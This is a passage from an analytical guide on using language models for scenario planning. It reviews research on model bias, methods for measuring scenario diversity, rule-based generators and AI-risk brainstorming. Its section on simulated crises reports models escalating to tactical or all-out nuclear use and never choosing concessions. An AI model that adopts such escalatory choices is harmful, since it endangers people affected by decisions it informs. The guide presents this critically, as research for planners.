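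The evidence on how models describe distant years is old. For *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) collected 1,080 one-sentence scenarios about Europe from reports by public institutions and had each model generate as many. In a blind test, 42 experts generally misclassified the scenarios and rated the human ones as the least human-like. Yet the models hardly distinguished one decade from another. GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence about renewable hydrogen when asked about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050. GPT-4 called hydrogen a "mainstream" energy carrier in 2030, a "vital" one in 2040 and an "integral part" of the energy landscape in 2050.

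A single sentence leaves little room to describe change over time, and Kozachek does not report how much the human scenarios differed between the same years. The models tested are also several generations old, and there seems to be no comparable test of current models. A planner can repeat the test in minutes by asking a model for the same scenario in 2030 and 2050, removing the dates and asking a colleague which is which.

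### Simulated crises

International crises are a useful test of the training-data prior because strategists have written so much about how they escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran 150 simulations with five models. In each, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 days and chose among 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start. In simulations that began without a conflict, GPT-4's base model chose nuclear attack for 7% of its actions, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose it for about 0.2%, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose it. The base model was more dramatic than the assistant, as in the fiction study.

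Rivera and colleagues suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the training text may be one reason models escalate. Scholars of international relations seem to study how nations escalate more than how they de-escalate, and models may have absorbed that emphasis.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one player reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic attack in 76%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when a rule simulating accidents escalated its chosen action. No model picked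 any of the eight concessions on the list in about 650 choices.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models chose one action from a fixed list to recommend for a named country. The test contained no game, so it is not a replication. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of the escalation answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending on the model. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

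### What the escalation rates measure

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare the tasks while keeping the model the same.

| Experiment | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from a list | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an opponent | Tactical level reached in 17% of games |
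| Payne, with deadline | 12–20 turns, with territory deciding the winner | Tactical level reached in all games |
| Touchent | One move, with an instruction to win and no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, and a game counted if it included at least one nuclear strike. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would count, which is still only about half of the 95% that Payne reports.

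The rules also favoured escalation. In Payne's game, the player who chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats against cities earned little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numerical value of each action, but they saw the results after every turn, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. The prompts encouraged escalation too. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered".

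Payne responds to the charge that the Cold War setting primed the models by noting that they behaved very differently under identical briefings, and that each played both sides. This is good evidence that the briefing did not dictate every move. But the behaviour the models shared could come from either the training text or the rules, because all the games used the same scoring and so gave the models a common incentive. Nobody seems to have repeated the games with a rule that rewards compromise.

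Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small Mistral model. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%, but it also narrowed the spread of outcomes, which a scenario planner would not want.

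The training text may still explain some of the pattern. Payne mentions that models may have learned from Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and that they may lack the fear that restrains human leaders. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could reflect how people write about North Korea. It could also reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, since some of the models' answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues could not identify the cause because developers do not disclose their training data. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the strategic literature.

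These rates vary so much between experiments that planners should not treat any of them as the chance of escalation in a real crisis or as a fixed property of a model. The unused concessions are more helpful because they suggest a future to check for. If none of the crisis scenarios has a leader who backs down and survives politically, the team should ask for one.

### The argument over dominant visions

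Peter's conference paper *The Politics of Homogeneity* argues that language models not only repeat common ideas about the future but also present the outlook of powerful institutions as common sense to users around the world. Peter argues that this steers attention and investment towards a limited set of "futures worth building" and dismisses the rest as noise, and attributes it to developers' design choices, whatever their intentions. On this view, a ministry in Nairobi and a retailer in Warsaw could both end up planning for futures that neither would have chosen to describe.

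One reply is that human planners read the same literature. They attend the same conferences, cite the same reports and have their own blind spots, while a model has also learned from obscure theses, local newspapers and forgotten forecasts that no group of workshop participants could read. A model can also suggest an option that experts left out. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. The experts had offered only a choice between cooperating and refusing.

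The reply is right about what a model can produce, but Peter's argument concerns what it produces by default. Claude Sonnet could discuss a nuclear strike in moral language, which Touchent measured by counting words about ethics, human cost and excessive force, but when the strike was unnecessary it did so in 43% of its English runs and 80% of its Japanese ones. An obscure future helps a planner only if something in the request leads the model to produce it. Human planners who share a literature also differ in their jobs, neighbours and memories, but those differences won't shape their scenarios if they all accept the same model's first answer. Still, Peter's argument is theoretical. To show that models have narrowed what societies plan for, researchers would have to compare organisations that use them with organisations that do not.

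### Searching for an absent future

A team can begin by listing categories of scenario before it reads any drafts, so that the drafts do not limit which categories it considers. For the furniture plan, these might include a new legal duty, a change in household habits, a slow decline without a crisis, and a compromise between groups that usually oppose each other. The team then asks the model for a scenario in each category that the drafts missed. A good scenario names specific actors and causes, rather than stating only that "new regulations" changed the market.

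Material from outside the usual foresight literature can supply those specifics. The retailer might use Polish consumer-court rulings, newsletters from tenants' associations or interviews with furniture repairers, and ask someone outside the strategy team to choose the material. Pasting in text may not be enough. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, much less than the instruction to think about de-escalation did. The team should therefore require that each scenario include one driver taken from the documents, with the source passage cited.

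A harder test is whether the model can describe a future that past planners missed. Old cases are unsuitable because their outcomes are already in a current model's training text. If the model were asked to plan for NASA in 2006, it would probably include commercial spaceflight, which the agency's managers in Houston had dismissed. A fairer test uses developments that occurred after the model's training text ended, with web search switched off and only documents that predate those developments in the prompt.

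Suppose the retailer lists ten such developments that its last scenario set missed, and writes down in advance what would count as a match. In 60 drafts, the model produces two of them without help. It produces four more when the team names the category, such as consumer law, and the last four only when the team describes the event itself. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but the team can use the results to decide what to do next. For the last four, it should find out who saw them coming and consult those people or their writings before requesting more drafts.

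## Measuring the range of a scenario set and filling its gaps

The retailer's team now has dozens of drafts and a few scenarios from outside the models, and it must choose three to five for managers to read. To judge whether the chosen scenarios cover a wide range, the team needs a way to measure range and a baseline for comparison. The obvious baseline is the scenario sets people wrote before language models, though many of those were narrow.

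### How wide human sets are

Most published scenarios about sustainable development follow a few patterns, which researchers call archetypes. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) lists the six archetypes in the most widely used scheme: business as usual, economic optimism, reformed markets, regional competition, regional sustainability and global sustainable development.

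Lauer, de Castro and Carpintero (2024), in *Between continuous presents and disruptive futures*, measured how far global environmental scenarios depart from the present. They found 993 uses of these scenarios in 243 academic works, and 342 distinct scenarios after removing repeats and slight adaptations. They coded whether each one kept three features of today's world: a capitalist economy, government by nation states, and a culture that places humans above nature. Of the 342 scenarios, 294 (86%) kept all three features, 37 dropped one, five dropped two and five dropped all three. The remaining scenario, in which another species or civilisation rules the planet, did not fit the scheme. Nine storylines written for climate research were the source of 588 of the 993 uses.

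The 86% may be somewhat too high, because Lauer and colleagues assumed that any feature a scenario did not mention stayed as it is today, and they searched only for works in English. It is also not an error rate, since a planner could reasonably think that capitalism and nation states will outlast 2050. Still, if a team finds its model's scenarios conventional, a workshop might not have done better.

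By contrast, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, examined six major global sets of human-written scenarios and found that they performed relatively well on diversity. This is compatible with the 86% because the two studies measured different things. A measure of range captures only the differences that someone has chosen to measure, so five storylines can differ greatly in population, trade and technology even though all of them keep the nation state.

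### Coverage of driver combinations

The simplest measure of range is the share of driver combinations that a scenario set includes. Suppose the team chooses three drivers for the Polish market, each with two values. That makes eight combinations, and four scenarios can cover at most half of them.

| Scenario | Household incomes | Furniture | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rise | Bought | Open |
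| B | Rise | Rented | Restricted |
| C | Stagnate | Bought | Restricted |
| D | Stagnate | Rented | Open |

Some sets of four scenarios cover the drivers better than others. Any two of these drivers can combine in four ways, and there are three pairs of drivers, which makes 12 pairings. The set in the table includes all 12. Suppose a model instead writes four scenarios in which people buy furniture when incomes rise and rent it when incomes stagnate, with one open-trade and one restricted-trade version of each. That set also covers four of the eight combinations, but only 10 of the 12 pairings. Its readers would never see a prosperous Poland in which people rent their furniture by choice, and might conclude that only hardship could make renting popular.

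Coverage depends heavily on the list of drivers. The 15 drivers that Ross and Ross used, with three values each, make 945 pairings, of which four scenarios can include at most 420. Adding drivers to the list therefore lowers coverage even though the scenarios have not changed. If a team forgets a driver, the measure does not show the resulting gap. Coverage also treats every empty combination as equally important, including impossible ones.

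### Distances between scenarios

A second way to measure range is to calculate how far apart the scenarios are. The analyst gives each driver value a number, such as 1 for low growth and 3 for high growth, and calculates the distance between two scenarios from their differences on all drivers. Carlsen reports such distances for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines that climate researchers use to describe how world society might develop up to 2100. SSP1 describes a turn towards sustainability, SSP2 a middle course, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 growing inequality and SSP5 rapid growth powered by fossil fuels.

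| Distance | Pairs of storylines |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | SSP1 and SSP3 |
| 5.5 | SSP3 and SSP5 |
| 4.8 | SSP4 and SSP5 |
| 4.6 | SSP2 and SSP5 |
| 3.9 | SSP1 and SSP4; SSP1 and SSP5; SSP2 and SSP3 |
| 3.7 | SSP1 and SSP2; SSP3 and SSP4 |
| 2.2 | SSP2 and SSP4 |

The ten distances add up to 41.8, so the mean is 4.18. If managers will read only three scenarios, SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5 have the highest average distance of the ten possible trios, at (5.6 + 3.9 + 5.5)/3 = 5.0. SSP1, SSP2 and SSP4 average (3.7 + 3.9 + 2.2)/3, or about 3.3, which ties for the lowest. The scenarios in each trio have different titles and plots, so a planner who reads only one trio might not notice how much narrower the second is.

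The mean distance can mislead when sets differ in size. All five storylines together have a mean distance of 4.18, lower than that of the best trio, although they include that trio and so cover at least as wide a range. Adding SSP2 and SSP4 lowers the mean because they lie between the others and close to each other. The distance between these two is 2.2, the smallest in the set, so a team that had to cut one scenario would lose little range by dropping either.

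The mean distance can also be the same for a balanced set and a lopsided one. Suppose three scenarios differ on a single driver, measured from 0 to 10. The mean distance between them is 6.7 whether they sit at 0, 5 and 10 or at 0, 1 and 10, although two scenarios in the second set are nearly the same. The smallest distance is 5 in the first set and 1 in the second. Carlsen warns against both unbalanced and narrow sets, and a team can guard against both by reporting the smallest distance alongside the mean.

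Any fault in the list of drivers carries over into the distances between scenarios. If the retailer's team lists "household incomes" and "consumer spending" separately, it counts nearly the same difference twice. The team doesn't have to choose drivers if it uses embedding similarity, but scenarios with different ideas can then look alike because they share a topic, as the dispute over the 0.8 threshold showed.

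Even a perfect distance score would not show whether a scenario matters to the team's plan. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore search both for diverse scenarios and for those that expose a policy's weaknesses. For the retailer, four very different futures would be a poor test of the plan if the stores all made money in each one. A fifth scenario, close to one of the four but with rents just high enough to close half the stores, might be more useful than another distant one.

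### An early test of a model as judge

Carlsen also tried ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, as a substitute for the calculation. Carlsen gave the model the five storylines and asked it to compare them. It grouped SSP1 with SSP5 and SSP2 with SSP4, and described SSP3 as the odd one out. The exercise took less than 15 minutes.

The grouping agrees well with the table. Of the 15 ways to divide five storylines into two pairs and one left over, the model's grouping has the smallest total distance within the pairs. But one of the reasons in its output, that SSP1 and SSP5 both focus on sustainable development, was wrong, because SSP5 relies on fossil fuels. The storylines may also have been in the model's training text, since climate researchers had published and discussed them for years.

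In this test, the model judged the differences between five texts that people had written and generated no scenarios itself. Carlsen took the result as good news for people who want more surprising scenarios, but a model could judge differences well and still write five versions of business as usual when asked for new scenarios. The test supports the more modest use of having a model flag near-duplicate drafts for a person to check.

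### Effective number

Coverage and distance suit a final set of a few scenarios. To judge the larger batch of drafts from which the team selects, it helps to count how often each future recurs. Suppose a colleague sorts ten drafts by their main idea and finds seven about steady growth, one about a recession, one about renting and one about a buy-back law. There are four ideas, but most drafts repeat one of them. The effective number allows for this:

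effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of drafts with idea i and ln is the natural logarithm. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in brackets comes to 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6. The batch has as much variety as one that divides its drafts equally among 2.6 ideas. If the four ideas had been equally common, the result would have been 4.

Another common formula, 1/Σ pᵢ², gives more weight to frequent ideas and returns 1.9 for the same batch, so two teams should compare results only if they used the same formula. How the drafts are sorted matters even more. If the colleague splits the steady-growth drafts into four about exports and three about wages, the batch has five ideas instead of four, and its effective number rises from 2.6 to 4.1. The person sorting should settle the categories before reading the drafts and use the same ones for every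 source.

Lauer and colleagues coded three features in 342 scenarios from the human literature. The features can be present or absent in eight combinations, but the scenarios are spread so unevenly across them that the effective number of combinations is just under two.

A low effective number is better evidence about the source of the drafts than about the set that planners will read, because the team can discard six of the seven steady-growth drafts and keep one scenario for each idea with little loss. A low number is a problem mainly because it suggests that the source could produce rare ideas that have not yet appeared in the batch. The effective number also doesn't measure how much ideas differ, so four kinds of recession would score as high as a recession, a boom, a war and a new law.

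### The curve of new ideas

To decide whether to request more drafts, the team can count the new ideas each batch adds. In an invented example, the first ten drafts contain six drivers, the next ten add three, the third ten add one and the fourth ten add none. The total rises steeply and then levels off when plotted against the number of drafts. Ecologists use the same kind of curve to judge whether further trapping would turn up new species.

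For a quick check on a single batch, the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next draft contains a new idea at roughly the share of drafts whose idea has appeared only once. In the batch split 7, 1, 1, 1, three of the ten drafts contain such an idea, so the chance is about 30% and it would be too early to stop generating drafts.

When the curve levels off, the team has nearly exhausted what this model writes in response to this request. The team can reasonably stop generating drafts at that point, but it may not have found every plausible future. A different model, a Polish tenants' newsletter or a conversation with a furniture repairer might add new scenarios. If several unrelated sources add none, the team can be more confident in its coverage, though all of them could still miss the same futures.

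All four measures are more informative as comparisons than as scores. The retailer could ask a few employees to write four scenarios before they see any drafts, then measure their set and the model's set with the same drivers and categories. If the model's set covers 10 of 12 pairings, that means little by itself, but it means more if the employees' set covers only seven.

### Building the set by rule

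A team can decide which futures the set must contain and use the model only to write them up, instead of measuring the set afterwards. The simplest way to do this is morphological analysis. The analysts list the drivers and the possible values of each, then check each pair of values and mark those that cannot occur together. A program deletes every combination that contains a forbidden pair. If each driver has three values, forbidding one pair removes a ninth of all combinations, so a few dozen judgements can shrink millions of combinations to a much smaller number.

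The resulting list may still be too long to read. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2021) presents a method for filtering such a list down to a few plausible combinations that differ from each other.

Cross-impact balance replaces the yes-or-no judgements with scores. Experts score how strongly each value of each driver promotes or hinders every value of every other driver, usually from −3 to +3. To check a scenario, a program adds up the scores that each possible value of a driver receives from the other drivers' values in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if every driver has its highest-scoring value, or one tied for highest.

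*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five acquaintances who influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations (3⁵). In one of them, Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to the total for Tom agreeing, while Max's disagreement subtracts 2. Tom's indifference is inconsistent with the others' opinions because agreeing has the highest total, at 1, compared with 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing.

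The program can then change every inconsistent opinion to the one with the highest total and check again. Changing Tom's opinion may make someone else's inconsistent, but in this example the process settles after five rounds. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the rest disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. People easily miss such indirect effects when they build a scenario by intuition.

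Which scenarios the method excludes depends on the experts' scores. If the experts believe that rising incomes strongly discourage renting, the prosperous Poland with rented furniture will probably fail the consistency test, and the program will remove it more reliably than any workshop would. A scenario that fails the test conflicts with the experts' beliefs about cause and effect, but it could still happen.

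This becomes a larger concern when a language model supplies the scores. A system with 15 drivers of three values each needs 1,890 scores, too many for most committees, so delegating the work is tempting. Ross and Ross had their simulated experts attach a confidence level from 1 to 5 to every score. The program then varied the scores at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the least confident judgements and 0.2 for the most confident. A conventional assumption that the model scores with high confidence therefore passes almost unchanged into every pathway. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their method does not model breaks in which the system itself changes, and that consistent scores do not guarantee a coherent story.

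The team can test how much the results depend on a few judgements by reversing the scores it finds least convincing and running the program again. If changing one score from −3 to +1 produces a new future, the team knows which belief had excluded it and can ask someone who understands the furniture trade whether that belief is true.

### How Polyscene finds its scenarios

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance produce combinations of driver values, but not the events that lead to them. Polyscene, the search program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, also produces the events. In its main case study, an imaginary trading organisation wants to know which wars could break out among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

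The analyst supplies 65 types of event, adapted from a catalogue that researchers use to classify international news, and states when each can happen. For instance, a country can launch a major attack only if it is already at war with its target or has massed forces against it. The analyst also specifies what each country wants and which outcomes matter to the organisation, in this case its trade partnerships and the six economies. For each of the 15 pairs of countries, the driver is whether the two are at war. A script then works out the starting relations from a week of news before 1 January 2021 and from tables of alliances, borders and sanctions.

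Polyscene searches every sequence of up to five events, a limit that Abdelwahed and colleagues call the budget. It rejects a sequence if a country acts without a motive, if the events are unconnected, if nothing that matters to the organisation changes, or if the outcome is the expected one, with no pair of countries at war. It keeps one of the remaining sequences for each combination of wars. The search takes about eight seconds and returns eight scenarios, five with one war and three with two.

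Those eight scenarios put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three of the five did fight before 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran and Ukraine and Russia and the United States, did not. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in the scenarios went to war. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three that fought 2.2% of the time.

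Random choice is easy to beat, though. The script had already labelled Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and a hostile pair needs only two events to reach war, massing forces and striking. A newspaper reader in January 2021 might have named the same conflicts. The definition of war also helped. A pair counted as at war at the start only if each side had used force against the other at least 280 times within a week, but afterwards a two-day exchange of strikes was enough. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that they could not repeat the weekly count five years later.

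The scenarios also match real outcomes better than their causes. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support, although Iran is labelled hostile to it. In the shipping study, container lines avoid the Suez route because of a blockage that the authorities later clear, whereas the real diversion from December 2023 followed attacks on ships. The endings of these scenarios would have prepared a planner well, but the events leading to them would have been the wrong warning signs to watch for.

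### What the budget and the analyst leave out

Abdelwahed and colleagues present Polyscene as a remedy for the biases of human workshops because it does not favor familiar futures. But the analyst's choices and the budget narrow the range of scenarios before the search begins.

The budget favours futures that need few steps. The number of outcomes rises with the budget in the conflict study, but not in the study of a European manufacturer whose parts arrive through the Suez Canal.

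| Events allowed | Outcomes, conflict study | Outcomes, Suez study |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 11 | 3 |

The conflict curve is still rising at seven events. One outcome that five events could not reach combines the Russia–Ukraine war with a war between Iran and the United States. Both wars were under way in June 2025.

The Suez curve is flat, but the set lacks the factory stoppages of January 2024, when diverted ships delayed parts and materials for Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin plants in Europe. Under Polyscene's rules, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts, so five events are too few to produce a stoppage. With a budget of seven events, there are still only three outcomes. A larger budget keeps every outcome that a smaller one found, so these are the same three, and the stoppages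 are still missing. A team that relied on the curve of new ideas would have stopped searching at four events.

Generating more scenarios cannot produce a future that depends on an event nobody wrote into the rules. During the Panama Canal drought, the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail. Polyscene's shipping rules include no railway, so its scenario sends the ships around South America. Abdelwahed and colleagues write that when a topic is built this way, "the set inherits those choices".

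The choice of countries matters as much as the choice of events. Six countries make 15 pairs, while 20 would make 190, so the study left out most possible wars. Hindsight may also have shaped the list, and Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration of what the program would have returned, not as an independent test. A stronger test would be to fix the countries, events and budget today and compare the scenarios with what happens in 2031. A quicker test would be to have several analysts write the inputs separately and compare the resulting scenario sets. If one analyst's rules allow a factory to stop after a single late delivery and another's require three, the difference between their sets would show how much the range depends on who wrote the rules.

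Polyscene does provide a written record of those choices. Anyone can read the rules, see that the railway is missing and add it, but there is no equivalent way to inspect a language model and find out why it left out the rental boom.

### Using a model to fill in the set

A language model can help before and after the search in a rule-based method while people keep control of the selection. Before the search, it can suggest drivers and events. If analysts ask how cargo might cross Panama when the canal is short of water, a model could well mention the railway. The analysts still decide whether to add it, and they can use the curve of new ideas to see when further suggestions have become repetitive.

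After the search, the model can turn each selected combination into a narrative. The retailer's team would use a separate conversation for each scenario so that one story does not influence another. Each request should state every driver value and ask for a chain of causes that explains how those values could occur together.

The model may not keep to the values it is assigned. If those values are rising incomes and Poles renting their furniture, it might add a recession halfway through to explain the renting, returning to the more familiar story. A colleague who has not seen the assigned values can check for this by reading each narrative and writing down the values it describes. If the colleague records "incomes stagnate" for scenario B, the set is missing the planned combination of rising incomes and rented furniture, and the team should have the story rewritten before any manager reads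 it.

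## Scenarios for AI governance: what models add and leave out

AI policy is one of the few fields in which researchers have given models and people the same foresight task. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. The comparison covers lists of risks rather than complete scenarios, but it is still relevant to scenarios because they can only include developments that a person or a model has already proposed.

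### A Futures Wheel run by a model

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method that starts with one development written in the middle of a sheet of paper. Participants ask what might happen next and write their answers around it. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. For example, if children take their questions to a talking toy, parents may explain less at home. As a result, children may start school with larger gaps in their knowledge. In the third round, participants would ask what those gaps lead to.

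Fröhling and colleagues chose four uses of AI, ranging from widespread to hypothetical: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers. Six agents, all copies of the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1 mini, filled in each wheel without seeing one another's answers. Each agent's persona consisted only of an attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents then sorted their third-round consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and a model removed duplicate risks. The researchers ran this process 30 times for each use.

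The attitudes were meant to balance risks and benefits. In a pilot without them, over 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. With them, an average run produced 86 consequences for the toy, 32 of them risks, and 110 for the griefbot, 58 of them risks. Removing duplicates left 27 risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. But the process kept only the risks, so the final lists left out the benefits that the optimistic agents had contributed.

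For comparison, 42 laypeople and 42 experts, including teachers, psychologists and nurses, filled in wheels on a website, each working alone. Of these 84, 36 could request suggestions from a model. Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing their source; 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's. Seven "domain leaders", four of them doctoral candidates, gave interviews and rated risks from both sources.

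### What the agents found and what they missed

The agents listed more risks than people did without a model's help. Raters received 25 to 32 risks from the agents for each use. For the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app, each unaided group of six experts produced 7 to 17 risks, and each unaided group of six laypeople produced 14 to 20. Groups that could ask a model for suggestions produced 13 to 33, so the number of risks alone does not justify leaving people out.

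The agents also wrote about larger institutions. Their griefbot list included mourning rituals that lose legal recognition and courts overloaded with lawsuits over AI avatars, whereas laypeople wrote about loneliness and the need for more counselling. The leaders found the agents' lists broad, and one had never thought about some of the risks in that way.

Even so, the leaders added 19 risks of their own. For example, a child might tell only the toy about abuse, and neither the school nor the police would find out. Griefbots might take over arranging funerals, and the assisted-dying app might create a grey market in drugs. A regulator could investigate each of these situations, but would find it much harder to know what to do about an agent's warning that "ethical decay spreads widely through societies".

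Social effects made up between 42% and 78% of the risks the agents generated, depending on the use, and none of the rated risks was environmental. The 84 participants raised no environmental risks either. Only the two leaders interviewed about the toy did, saying that its widespread adoption could add to electronic waste. Fröhling and colleagues also tried the generation step with GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. Social consequences dominated and environmental ones were almost absent with all three models, so combining them would not have corrected the shortage of environmental risks.

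More runs would not have closed the gap either. The number of unique risks levelled off after about 20 runs, and their spread across six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) hardly changed from run to run, with an average similarity above 0.95. Because the categories are broad, two runs could have the same spread and still contain different risks. But a category that is empty in every run is a clear warning that risks may be missing.

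The counts also overstate the number of separate ideas. The prompt for removing duplicates asked for items with "exactly the same meaning", so similar items stayed in. At least eight of the 21 risks listed for the companion chatbot describe a decline in mental health or mental-health care, and grouping that list by main idea would leave far fewer than 21.

### More systemic, or only worded that way?

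Fröhling and colleagues wanted systemic risks, which could spread and affect whole markets, public health, fundamental rights or society at large. After they combined the raters' votes, 93% of the agents' risks counted as systemic. For people working alone, the figure was between 12% and 50% in five of the six groups that worked on the toy, the griefbot and the app. In the sixth group, made up of doctors and nurses who considered the app, all seven risks counted as systemic.

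The difference is much smaller in the individual ratings. The table gives the share of ratings in which raters judged a risk to be systemic, with experts and laypeople combined.

| AI use | Agents | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| Griefbot | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| Assisted-dying app | 78% | 63% | 63% |

Combining raters' votes by majority can exaggerate a gap, because a risk that 55% of raters call systemic counts in full while one that 45% call systemic does not count at all.

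The instructions may also have helped the agents. Their third-round prompt included a definition of a systemic consequence, in terms of international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and an instruction to produce several. The cards on which experts rated the risks also included a definition of systemic risk. Fröhling and colleagues do not report giving such a definition to the people who filled in the wheels.

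Some of the agents' risks differ from the people's mainly in scale. A layperson wrote that the toy could cause "social difficulties in life", and the agents wrote that "social skill deficits become widespread among children". The concern is the same, but only the second is phrased to fit the definition of systemic risk. The two lists also went to different expert panels, so one panel may have been more willing to call risks systemic.

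The agents probably wrote more often about society as a whole, since the difference appears for all three uses. But the experiment cannot show whether this came from better foresight or better instructions. A fairer test would give both sides the same definition, have an editor put both lists into the same style, and mix them before rating. Meanwhile, a policy team can try the simpler remedy of giving its own staff the definition.

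### Novelty, variety and help from AI

The study's main text describes the risks people proposed as neither novel nor original, with average scores of 1 to 2.3 out of 5 for most uses. The detailed ratings in its appendix do not support this. For novelty, the agents scored 2.88 on the toy, 2.95 on the griefbot and 2.88 on the app, while people working alone scored 3.11, 2.78 and 2.98. The agents had a clear advantage only in the originality of their griefbot risks, at 3.26 against 2.71.

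Experts considered the risks people identified more specific to the toy and the app, and thought they would need to learn less before working with them. They found the risks agents identified for the griefbot considerably more useful for policy, at 4.03 against 3.16, but saw little difference in usefulness for the toy.

The agents did better on variety. Fröhling and colleagues calculated an index of how evenly each list was spread across the six categories. The index converts into an effective number of categories, which would be 6 for a perfectly even list.

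| AI use | Agents | Laypeople alone | Experts alone | Laypeople with AI | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Toy | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Griefbot | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Assisted-dying app | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

In seven of eight comparisons, the agents' lists were more varied than those of people working alone. List length may account for part of the difference, since the experts listed only seven risks for the app. Length is a weaker explanation for the griefbot result, because laypeople listed 18 risks and almost all of them were social.

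Access to AI suggestions had mixed results. Risks were more varied for the griefbot and the app, but the number of categories laypeople covered for the toy fell from 2.4 to 1.3. The share of "systemic" risk ratings rose for the griefbot, fell for the toy and stayed the same for the app. Each group had six people, and each condition had different people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. They give no reason to assume that adding a model to a brainstorming session will broaden the range of ideas.

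### Simulated stakeholders and the risks they did not match

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, replaced the attitudes with roles. Two of the three had also worked on the Futures Wheel study. Their program starts with a few stakeholders in an AI system, such as a developer and a regulator, and prompts the model, in each role, to name others with a stake, repeating this until few new roles appear. The agents playing these roles then pass the risks they generate along a network, and the program can give priority to risks from roles that connect otherwise separate groups, such as a parent or a mental-health researcher.

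Zhou and colleagues compared the models' risks with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops. Only 108 of the 244 (44%) matched a risk from the models. The other 136 are the most direct measure so far of what models leave out on an AI policy topic. They do not show that people identify a wider range of risks than models, because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the models' risks the practitioners missed, and practitioners in a ninth workshop would probably have missed some of the 244 too.

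Risks from the connecting roles scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, about 1.1 points more than risks from a single prompt. But the researchers scored only risks that practitioners had also identified, so entirely new risks could not raise the score. The result shows that the program can find the less obvious of the risks that people also found. Earlier research had already described one of the top-scoring risks, that users might come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships.

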